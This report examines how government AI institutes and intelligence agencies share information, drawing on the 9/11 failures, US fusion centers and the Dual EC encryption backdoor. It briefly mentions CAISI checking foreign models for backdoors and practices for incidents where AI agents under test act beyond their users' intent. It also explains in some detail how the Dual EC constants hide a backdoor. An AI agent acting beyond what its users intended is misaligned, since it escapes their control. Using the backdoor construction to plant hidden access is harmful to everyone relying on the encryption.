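# Information sharing between government AI institutes and national security agencies

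## What AI institutes and intelligence agencies know, and how they can share it

Governments study the dangers of advanced AI through two types of organisation. Civilian AI institutes test models, usually with help from the companies that build them, to find out what the models can do and how they fail. Intelligence and cyber agencies watch foreign states, criminals and terrorists, mostly in secret. Information sharing between them includes test results, warnings about attackers, technical methods and sometimes access to the models. Britain and the United States have both types of organisation.

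The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. By its own account in mid-2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before their release. It belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

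Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has officially been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign systems, including for possible backdoors.

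The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes its two jobs as foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). Signals intelligence is information gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The cybersecurity work includes protecting sensitive government systems. The NSA also has a unit for AI security, which it set up in 2023 as the AI Security Center and which had become the Super Intelligence Security Center by October 2026. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has a public-facing part called the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and public bodies on how to withstand cyberattacks.

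### Two halves of a warning

AI institutes can measure what models are able to do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests on closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Producing these figures requires a set of tasks, access to the models, and people who know how to get the best out of a model, so nobody could get them by intercepting messages.

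An intelligence agency may know who wants to use such a model, and against whom. It may also know what a foreign laboratory is building before the laboratory announces it. An institute has to wait until it can run or query the model. CAISI, for example, could assess GLM-5.2 as a public product only after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. An agency with a good source might have heard of the model while it was still in training.

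The division is rough, since the NSA also has deep technical skills and has led the US government's testing of the most capable models since June 2026. But few bodies have access to both models and adversaries.

Suppose that an American company releases a closed model in March, and CAISI finds that it can break into a control program that many water companies use. The finding is worrying, but CAISI doesn't know which groups, if any, will try this, and the water companies have plenty of other repairs to make. In the same month, the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign criminal gang discusses holding a water company to ransom. Its analysts rank the plan low because the gang has never managed to break into industrial equipment. Both judgements are sensible given the facts behind them, but anyone who had both sets of facts would see that a gang with a motive is about to gain the one skill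 it lacks. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI's figures indicate, the gang may be able to download a model of that strength between July and October, and no company would be able to monitor how the gang used it.

Both AI institutes and intelligence agencies have reasons to limit what they share. An intercepted message can reveal how the agency got it, and a target who learns of the interception will change phones. The institutes depend on companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. CAISI's agreements are voluntary too. Developers have a reason to be less frank about their models' weaknesses if they suspect the institute will pass what they say to an agency that also spies.

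### The rules on secret information

Secrecy rules determine much of what AI institutes and intelligence agencies can share. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies.

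AI test results can fall under these rules because officials may classify information about the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security, provided that the government owns or controls the information or had it produced. Basic research with no clear link to national security must stay unclassified. A general score on a coding test would therefore normally stay unclassified, while a working attack on a power station's software might be classified. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. This matters here because institutes and agencies share information in order to combine it.

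Britain also has three tiers, but they do not match the American ones. According to the UK's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*, OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector produces. SECRET covers very sensitive information whose exposure could, for example, threaten life or seriously damage the country's security. TOP SECRET covers exceptionally sensitive material that directly supports national security and needs extremely strong protection.

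In the United States, a person may see a classified finding only if an agency has decided that they are eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know that particular information. The eligibility decision is what people usually mean by a security clearance, and under the statute in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), it normally has to rest on a background investigation. Because of the need-to-know condition, a CAISI scientist with a Top Secret clearance may read only the Top Secret reports that their own work requires. Under British policy, officials should balance the same need-to-know principle against a "need-to-share".

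Anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings into the new document, so one paragraph from an intercept can make part of an otherwise open evaluation classified. To limit this, under the White House order the classified part should go in a separate addendum whenever practicable.

By default, a US agency that receives classified information may pass it to another agency without asking the agency that produced it, as long as the new readers meet the three conditions. The producing agency, or originator, can override this default by marking the information ORCON, short for "originator control". Every further reader then needs the originator's consent. If the NSA sent CAISI a report with that marking, CAISI would need the NSA's consent before showing it to nuclear experts at the Department of Energy. The argument for the rule is that the originator best understands the danger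 to the source, but the originator may know little about who else could use the information. In an emergency that threatens lives or the defence of the country, an agency head may disclose even ORCON material to people without clearance, but must keep the disclosure small and report it promptly to the originator.

Agencies commonly get around the problem with a tearline, a portion of a report that gives the substance without identifying the source or method. The rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Most ORCON reports that contain threat information must include a tearline. If the tearline is missing or leaves out something useful, a recipient can request the missing text and propose the wording. Agencies should generally answer routine requests within seven days and urgent ones within 24 hours.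 They must give reasons for any refusal, which can be appealed.

In the water example, the full report might name the messaging service that the NSA had broken into. The tearline would say that a criminal group intends to attack water companies and hopes to use AI. Water companies can act on that, but a scientist at CAISI may find that it gives too little detail. Agencies may leave out counterintelligence, material from sensitive foreign partners and several other categories, so the reader often cannot tell how strong the evidence is. For unevaluated reports of domestic threats, the directive provides two labels for the source's credibility, "undetermined" and "potentially credible".

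### Six ways to share

The lightest arrangement is a liaison officer, who works in one body's offices but is employed by the other and still reports to it. An NSA liaison officer at CAISI would hear about the water result within days and could ask NSA colleagues whether anyone had shown an interest in water companies. The officer sends early results to the agency and explains what they mean. The agency often sends back only a request, such as to test one program before another, without giving the reason. This arrangement is cheap and quick, but it depends heavily on one person.

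Seconded staff go further, because they work for the host. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted stronger partnerships with the intelligence agencies, whereas Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Someone who moves like this brings judgement and contacts to the institute and returns with practical knowledge of model testing. Under US rules, however, officials who leave an agency may not take classified information with them.

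In joint testing, both sides work on the same model. The institute supplies access, the software for running the tests and experience in telling a real ability from a lucky run. The agency supplies realistic tasks and people who can judge whether the model's answer would work against a real target. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of US agencies that CAISI convened, is based on this idea. Institutes also test models jointly with one another. For example, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for coordinated evaluations and for exploring staff exchanges. Joint testing with an intelligence agency is harder because the test questions can be secret. A task built around an unpublished software flaw reveals to everyone who sees it that the agency knows about the flaw.

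British SECRET material requires secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure, so an AISI researcher cannot open it on an ordinary office laptop. This is one reason to build a shared secret facility, where cleared staff from both bodies can read the full reports and run a model against secret tasks. The agency gets the complete test record, and the institute gets the context that a tearline leaves out. The developer must agree to bring the model, or a protected connection to it, into the facility. Uncleared colleagues cannot enter or see many of the results.

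Written assessments reach the widest audience, though they range from secret papers for a few ministers to public warnings. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before. In an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that once took rare expertise. The head of the NCSC also published a letter in the *Financial Times*, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) notes. Institutes and agencies can also publish jointly. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and other bodies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents under test take significant actions that their users did not intend. In a joint document, the institute contributes its measurements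 and the agency contributes what it has seen attackers do, and both must remove anything that the reader with the lowest clearance may not see.

In the most centralized arrangement, one agency controls the whole process. It receives the models, sets the tests and holds the intelligence, so it can combine test results with intelligence itself. The US order of June 2026 moves some way in this direction. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release. The American Bazaar describes the classified benchmarking used to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", a decision made by the NSA's director. When one agency controls the process, little has to pass between institute and agency, but the civilian institute, other departments and the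 public learn only what the controlling agency chooses to release.

### Two opposite failures

Sometimes rules stop information from reaching the people who need it, because the reader lacks a clearance or the originator refuses consent. Often, people don't request a report because they don't know it exists, or they don't see why it matters. An analyst who has never seen a model evaluation, for example, may not realise that a test result changes the meaning of an intercept. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center, modelled on the offices that the United States set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to pool information about threats.

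Ties can also become so close that they do harm, and measures against the first failure can cause this one. Clearing every tester for secret work helps warnings arrive, but it leaves fewer people free to publish, so outside researchers cannot check the results. Companies may tell the institute less, and foreign governments may doubt that its technical advice is honest. Close ties can also threaten rights through mission creep, the gradual use of powers, data or tools for purposes other than the one that justified them. For example, records that a company hands over so that testers can study misuse of its model may contain ordinary users' conversations, which an intelligence agency could use for other purposes.

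## The September 11 failures and the US fusion centers

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The CIA, which gathers foreign intelligence, had known about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, for twenty months. The FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the country, began looking for them about two weeks before the attacks. Reformers have since cited the case as proof that agencies must share more information. The fusion centers created after the attacks shared more, but much of the information was useless, and some concerned people who had done nothing wrong.

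### Twenty months of missed chances

In January 2000 the CIA learned that the two men had travelled to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, and that al-Mihdhar had a US visa. In March it learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. CIA officers were required to nominate suspected terrorists for the State Department's watchlist, so that embassies and border posts would notice them. The agency had reminded its field offices of this a few weeks before the meeting, but nobody nominated the two men until August 2001.

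The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel, including officers on loan from the NSA and the FBI. An FBI officer working at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to tell the FBI, but it was never sent, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The same day, a CIA officer cabled colleagues that the FBI already had the information. The inspector general's team could not establish whether anyone had passed it on, and found no sign that anyone at the center had checked.

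The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter in the report of the official inquiry, describes four more chances in 2001. The first came in January, when the FBI and CIA were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in Yemen. A source they shared identified "Khallad", who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This tied al-Mihdhar to a man who had already killed Americans. But the source spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate for his FBI colleague. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the FBI could not read. The officer and his colleague were friends, and the commission saw the episode as an example of gaps in information sharing that arise even when everyone means well.

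In May a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the commission calls "John", reread the old cables. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Malaysia and never asked whether the men were in the United States. John later compared the CIA's approach to "zone defense", with each officer watching a region, while FBI agents each followed a particular person. Once al-Hazmi left Asia, he was outside the region that the CIA officers tracking him were responsible for.

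On June 11, CIA and FBI analysts met the New York agents who were working on the Cole case. "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed the agents three photographs from Kuala Lumpur. They asked why anyone had been following these men. Jane had read NSA reports linking al-Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but the reports carried a caveat that barred criminal investigators from seeing them without permission from a Justice Department office. "Dave", a CIA analyst at the meeting, knew about the visa, the flight to Los Angeles and Khallad. Nobody asked Dave what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed that he would speak up if he knew anything. Two days after the meeting, al-Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

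John had meanwhile asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. On August 21 she found the cable about Los Angeles and saw at once what it meant. Both men were on the watchlist within three days, but they were already in the country. On August 28 Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find al-Mihdhar and marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the Cole agents wanted to help, but Jane told him he could not because he worked on criminal cases. He replied that "someday someone will die". The search went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on September 11.

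Both men were using their real names, so the commission believed that the FBI might have found them if it had put more people on the search and had some luck. Officials could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and their detention alone might have derailed the plot.

In the same weeks, FBI agents in Minneapolis were worried about Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. One agent suspected that he was planning a hijacking. The CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He had spent the summer warning of a huge attack, but he regarded Moussaoui as an FBI matter and did not raise the case with the FBI or the White House. The FBI also asked Britain for help in August. British officials had no way of telling that this request mattered more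 than the others they received, and they treated it as one of many. On September 13, two days after the attacks, Britain obtained intelligence that Moussaoui had been at an al-Qaeda training camp.

### What the law allowed

Many accounts blame the September 11 failures on "the wall" between intelligence work and criminal investigation. Part of the wall came from law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get a court's approval before spying on foreign agents inside the United States. Courts held that the "primary purpose" of such surveillance had to be foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use the act to get around the requirements for an ordinary criminal warrant. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required officials to share relevant information with prosecutors and regulated how they did so. The procedures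 did not cover sharing between FBI agents.

Officials then restricted information sharing far more than the law required, as the 9/11 Commission (2004) recounts. The Justice Department office that took FISA applications to the court made itself the only channel for passing information to prosecutors, although the procedures gave it no such role. It threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if it lost control over what was passed on. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe that they could not share anything from FISA surveillance with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that officials were not sharing information as the procedures intended.

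The Cole agent whom Jane turned away in August could have joined the search, because al-Mihdhar fell within the existing criminal case and the NSA had approved giving its information to criminal agents. Jane had misread complicated rules. The caveat she obeyed in June was real, but it named the office that could lift it. Dave's silence is harder to classify, since he believed a rule bound him but did not try to find someone who was allowed to speak.

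The wall played no part in the unsent message, the untranslated interview or the missing watchlist entries. The CIA's inspector general attributed the watchlist failure to overwork, unclear responsibilities and bad management. The FBI had trouble using even its own information. Staff could not effectively search the files that held agents' notes, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* found that the bureau had no effective analysis programme. Changing the surveillance law would have removed the obstacle at no more than one of these moments.

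### The reforms of 2004

The 9/11 Commission argued in its chapter on reform, *How to Do It?*, that "information sharing" was too narrow a name for the problem. At its hearings, it repeatedly asked witnesses who the quarterback was. Nobody had been in charge of the al-Mihdhar case, with the power to call for intelligence from any agency, assign tasks and check that they were done.

The 9/11 Commission also wanted to change officials' incentives for sharing information. Officials risked prosecution or dismissal for disclosing too much but faced no penalty for disclosing too little. The "need to know" rule also depended on someone being able to tell in advance who would need a piece of information. The commission proposed that authors first write each report in its most shareable form and keep details of the source separate, much like a tearline. Readers could request more detail, and the system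 would record who had viewed what.

Congress adopted much of this in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the act created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the intelligence agencies, and made the National Counterterrorism Center the focus of the government's work against terrorism. Previously, the CIA's director had been responsible for coordinating the agencies while also running one of them. The act also called for an Information Sharing Environment, a set of common rules, standards and connected systems for terrorism information. President Bush appointed a manager for it in March 2006.

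The commission illustrated the counterterrorism center's intended role with an example very close to the real case. In the example, the NSA learns of a terrorism suspect's trip to Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok. The center identifies him, assigns the CIA to follow him abroad, alerts border officials and the FBI, and stays responsible for the case as he moves. The commission conceded that such a body "may concentrate too much power in one place", and said law or executive order must define its authority.

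Fusion centers extended information sharing to local police. An Oklahoma trooper had stopped al-Hazmi for speeding in April 2001 and had no way of knowing that the CIA had been interested in him. The first centers date from 2003. According to the Senate text in emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012), 37 existed by the time Congress specifically authorised them, many in states that foreign terrorists were unlikely to attack. There are now about 80. States and cities run them, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides money, staff and access to federal intelligence.

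A fusion center puts local police in an office with people from DHS and the FBI, and often with health officials, emergency services and private companies. Federal agencies use the center to send warnings to the police and to receive local observations. In the system that the Senate later examined, DHS staff turned those observations into draft intelligence reports, which headquarters reviewed before releasing them to other agencies.

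### The Senate investigation of 2012

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years investigating whether the fusion centers worked. Its staff read 610 draft reports that the centers had produced between April 2009 and April 2010. DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, mostly because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' rights. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS released, only 94 had any connection with terrorism. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop a plot.

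DHS could not say how much it had spent on fusion centers. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* gives federal estimates ranging from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, and states and cities added their own money. The article also describes reports on lawful activity, such as a Muslim community group's list of recommended books and American citizens speaking at mosques or talking to Muslim groups about parenting. Senator Tom Coburn, who had initiated the investigation, said in a statement from his office, "Instead of strengthening our counterterrorism efforts, they have too often wasted money".

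The subcommittee examined one case that is much like a warning an AI institute might have to judge. In November 2011 the Illinois fusion center announced that hackers in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and burnt out a pump. DHS intelligence staff repeated the claim to other agencies. Federal investigators then found no attack had taken place. A contractor on holiday in Russia had logged in months earlier to help the utility, and the pump had later broken down. Someone had seen a Russian address in the records but had not called the contractor whose name was beside it.

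DHS replied that the investigation was outdated, inaccurate and too narrow, because it judged the program by its reports and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) notes that the department had credited the centers with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union reports that the subcommittee's parent committee also defended the centers, issuing a statement that credited them with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

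DHS's criticism of the review's design had merit. The reports were more than two years old when the subcommittee published its findings, and counting them shows little about whether federal warnings helped local police. But the department could have answered with a list of cases in which the centers had been decisive, and the subcommittee found that the successes officials cited were exaggerated. The reports sent to Washington were also the part of the system meant to prevent another September 11.

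Later evaluations have not settled whether the fusion centers are useful. In 2013 the majority staff of the House Homeland Security Committee called the network a national asset that had not reached its potential. In December 2022 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, found little sign that the centers had meaningfully helped federal counterterrorism and no evidence that they had done much to reduce or solve serious crime. The institute campaigns for stricter oversight, so it is not neutral, but after nearly twenty years the centers' defenders had still not produced a convincing measure of what the centers achieve.

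### From terrorism to all crimes and hazards

Many towns and agencies faced no terrorist threat serious enough to justify sending staff, so the fusion centers attracted them by taking on all crimes. As health agencies, emergency services and companies joined, the remit grew to all hazards. In a 2017 DHS survey cited by the Brennan Center, 94 percent of centers listed counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16 percent of their analysts specialised in it. By then, federal grants covered about a third of the centers' funding. The other funders will naturally want help with crimes such as burglary and drug offences.

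The wider remit also made it easier to watch people who were not breaking the law. During the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, the Austin center collected social media announcements of a meditation circle and candlelight vigils, and sent its reports to the CIA and the immigration service, among others. Maine's center passed on a federal alert about piles of bricks left for rioters, a claim that originated with a far-right social media account. The Minnesota center received an FBI report of a possible car bomb attack on the National Guard, deleted the analyst's doubts about the source and presented the threat as definite, but no such attack took place.

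Some protests involved violence, and police had good reason to want warnings. Critics also pick the worst examples from large sets of leaked documents. The Intercept's *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (2026) acknowledges that many of the bulletins its reporters obtained deal with everyday police concerns such as bank card skimming. The Minnesota case is still alarming, whatever one thinks of the protests, because officers on the street could not know that someone had removed the doubts.

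Companies can also influence a center's work to serve their own interests. Activists in Oregon alleged in a lawsuit that the state's fusion center worked with a sheriff's unit funded entirely by Pembina, the energy company whose pipeline they opposed. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, says that immigration officers use fusion centers to obtain local police data that they could not otherwise use for deportations.

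Such complaints have been made under administrations of both parties, but they have become sharper. In September 2025 President Trump issued an order describing antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a domestic terrorist organisation. A month later, according to The Intercept, a fusion center in Miami circulated a 28-page bulletin that listed inflatable animal costumes as antifa propaganda and devoted a page to the National Lawyers Guild, whose members defend protesters in court. A center in Dallas urged police to monitor groups that it said had no known presence in the city. A White House spokesperson said the policy was aimed at "organized political violence and domestic terrorism". *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* (Patel, 2026) argues that the administration is using the cooperation between federal and local police that developed after 2001 against its political opponents.

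It is unclear who could stop this. The federal government supports the network but denies owning or controlling it, according to the Brennan Center, and state and local legislators often know little about what their center does.

### Leaks as the price of wide access

Sharing also puts secrets within reach of more people, some of whom will leak them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. They included about 250,000 State Department cables from embassies around the world, most of which had nothing to do with Manning's work. The State Department had put the cables on a military network after 2001 so that other agencies could use them. After the leak, it cut off that access, even for analysts who had used the cables properly. American diplomats also had to repair relations with people they had described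 frankly in the cables.

In June 2020 activists published BlueLeaks, a collection of records that hackers had taken from a company that ran websites for police departments and fusion centers. According to the Brennan Center, it contained hundreds of thousands of sensitive records from the FBI, DHS and other agencies. Better security on the agencies' own computers would not have prevented the theft.

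In 2026 hackers got into the Homeland Security Information Network, an unclassified DHS platform for sharing information with other agencies and outside partners. TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026) reports that the department did not yet know who the hackers were or what they had seen. DHS analysts had twice dismissed security software alerts as false. According to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*, this gave the hackers about three weeks, in which they deleted logs and stole files of login credentials. The audit trail that the 9/11 Commission wanted is a sensible safeguard, but someone has to read it, and an intruder may be able to erase it.

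### Lessons for AI warnings

The most useful lesson from 2001 for AI institutes is that circulating information does not ensure that anyone follows up on it. At least 50 people read the cables about al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, and none of them made sure that the FBI knew. If CAISI sends a worrying test result to ten agencies, each may assume that another is dealing with it. One named official should be accountable for the result and able to find out what the other nine agencies have done.

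Liaison officers don't guarantee that agencies will share information either. The CIA and FBI had exchanged staff before the attacks, but the crucial message remained a draft. The CIA's inspector general found that managers at the Counterterrorist Center had not clearly defined the responsibilities of officers on loan from other agencies. Yet John and Mary, who revived the case in 2001, were both on loan. An NSA officer at CAISI could be just as valuable if the job includes searching the NSA's files for anything relevant to CAISI's results, with working time set aside to do it.

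The problems caused by the wall could easily recur in an AI institute. Many model testers are new to secret work, and when newcomers are unsure of the rules, saying nothing is safer for them. A lawyer who answers questions within a day and a written list of results that staff may always share would probably help more than another statute.

The case for very wide access is much weaker in AI. The fusion centers serve thousands of police forces, and one series of bulletins about protests in Northern California went to some 14,000 officers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and few government teams can test them, so a warning from those tests can go first to a few dozen readers who know one another. The warning is also easier to check than a rumour about a stranger, since a second team can give the same model the same tasks. But each secret may be more dangerous, because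 leaking one working attack on common industrial software could do more harm than leaking a whole archive of police bulletins. The user records that a company hands over may also cover millions of people, even though few organisations are involved.

Any permanent office set up to handle rare events risks drifting from its purpose, as the fusion centers did. Staff who see few terrorists, or few dangerous models, will look for other work, and they will already have the data to do it. The Brennan Center wants Congress to give the fusion centers a special inspector general, two decades after the first of them opened. Appointing an outside auditor and writing down what the data is for would be far easier before an AI institute and an intelligence agency begin to pool their records.

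Scale is again a problem when a warning has to reach the people who can act on it. The United States has tens of thousands of water systems, most of them small, and few of their managers will ever speak to anyone at CAISI or the NSA. Fusion centers already have contacts with local utilities and could pass a warning on, but the Minnesota and Illinois cases show how doubts about information can get lost as it is passed along. An AI warning should therefore include the level of confidence in the same sentence as the threat, where a local analyst is less likely to cut it.

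## The Dual EC encryption standard and the UK's Huawei testing centre

AI institutes can draw on intelligence agencies' technical skill as well as their secret information. Signals intelligence agencies employ some of the best computer security specialists in the world, but part of their job is to break into systems, which makes their advice on protecting systems hard to trust. In the 2000s the NSA gave NIST, the standards agency that now houses CAISI, an encryption method that almost certainly contained a backdoor. From 2010 GCHQ helped run a British centre that searched for flaws in equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and Huawei's representative agreed to the centre's most damning reports.

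### How two constants can hide a back door

Encryption depends on random numbers. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use random numbers to make a secret key that scrambles their messages, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the key. Computers have few sources of real randomness, so they collect a little and stretch it with a formula called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number, its state, which it uses to calculate its next output and next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

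Dual EC is a generator of this type that uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding points on such a curve, so they can also multiply a point by a whole number. If the state is s, the generator calculates s × Q and releases most of the result's x-coordinate as output. It also calculates s × P, whose x-coordinate becomes the new state. Multiplying is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from s × Q to s, so the output should reveal nothing about the state.

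That protection fails against anyone who knows a number d for which P = d × Q. They can take s × Q from the output and multiply it by d to get s × P, which gives them the new state. For example, using ordinary numbers, if Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is 15. A state of 7 gives an output of 35 and a new state of 105, and anyone who knows d can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105 without learning the 7. Anyone could also find the 7 by dividing 35 by 5, but the equivalent division on an elliptic curve is impractical, so only someone who knows d can predict the outputs. Whoever chooses the constants can easily make sure that they know d.

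The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Some random numbers also cross the internet unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, just before the computers make the key. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) report in *Dual EC* that they and seven colleagues ran tests in which they replaced the constants in real encryption software with ones for which they knew d. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they recovered the generator's state in under three seconds for one product from the company RSA Security, and in about three hours for the hardest case in Microsoft's software.

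### How NIST came to adopt it

NIST writes encryption standards for the US government's unclassified systems, and companies around the world also use them. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA. The NSA contributed the Dual EC algorithm to an industry committee on which both agencies sat, and NIST based its own standard on the committee's draft. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the text, did not feel competent to judge the algorithm. "I'm really blowing smoke here," he wrote in one draft, asking for help from someone who understood the attacks.

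In October 2004 Kelsey asked another committee member, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that the designers could have generated Q in a way that would have made it much harder for them to know the secret number. But he wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey said he had not understood why this was significant.

By 2005, committee members knew that the constants could hide a back door. The NSA answered that it had generated them in "a secure, classified way", and that it wanted devices already using them to qualify for government certification. NIST added instructions for generating other constants, but it advised against using these alternatives and certified only products that contained the NSA's constants.

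In early 2006, outside researchers found another fault. The output was slightly biased, with some values more likely than others. NIST could have fixed the bias by dropping more bits from each output, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. The NSA said no fix was needed. NIST accepted this, and in June 2006 it published the standard with Dual EC as one of four approved generators.

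Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave the public warning in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they pointed out that the standard did not state how Q had been derived, and showed how anyone who knew its relationship to P could predict the output. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the problem to a wider audience with *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, and told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. Between July 2008 and March 2014, it issued 73 validation certificates for products containing Dual EC, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014).

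RSA Security made Dual EC the default generator in a commercial software library. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it, because it was biased and thousands of times slower than its rivals. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in the deal that made Dual EC the default.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. *The New York Times* reported in September 2013 that the agency's memos appeared to confirm that it had engineered the weakness in the 2006 standard. Within days NIST told people to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft of a revised standard.

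### What the NSA intended

Nobody outside the NSA has produced the secret number, so the case against the agency is circumstantial. The experts who examined the case for NIST reached different conclusions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, and Ron Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs in NIST's account that NIST or the NSA had tried to weaken the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but did not have enough information to decide whether it was complicit.

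Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, offered an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow and ugly, and that others were free to use different constants. This would explain why the NSA cared about certifying existing devices, but not why it silenced Johnson or paid RSA Security. The certification rule gave companies a strong reason to keep the NSA's constants. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the agency on any of these points. George also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in real life, which they had done in a paper posted a month earlier.

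A March 2007 revision also looks suspicious. NIST's first version let software mix extra data into the generator's state, which often stopped the back door from working. The revision added a step that made the back door work again. The official reason was to protect earlier random numbers if an attacker stole the state, but a simpler change would have done that. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that NIST had broken the back door by accident and that the NSA persuaded it to repair it. Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter.

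The evidence as a whole makes a deliberate back door by far the most likely explanation. It is far less certain what NIST's staff suspected and whether anyone pressured them.

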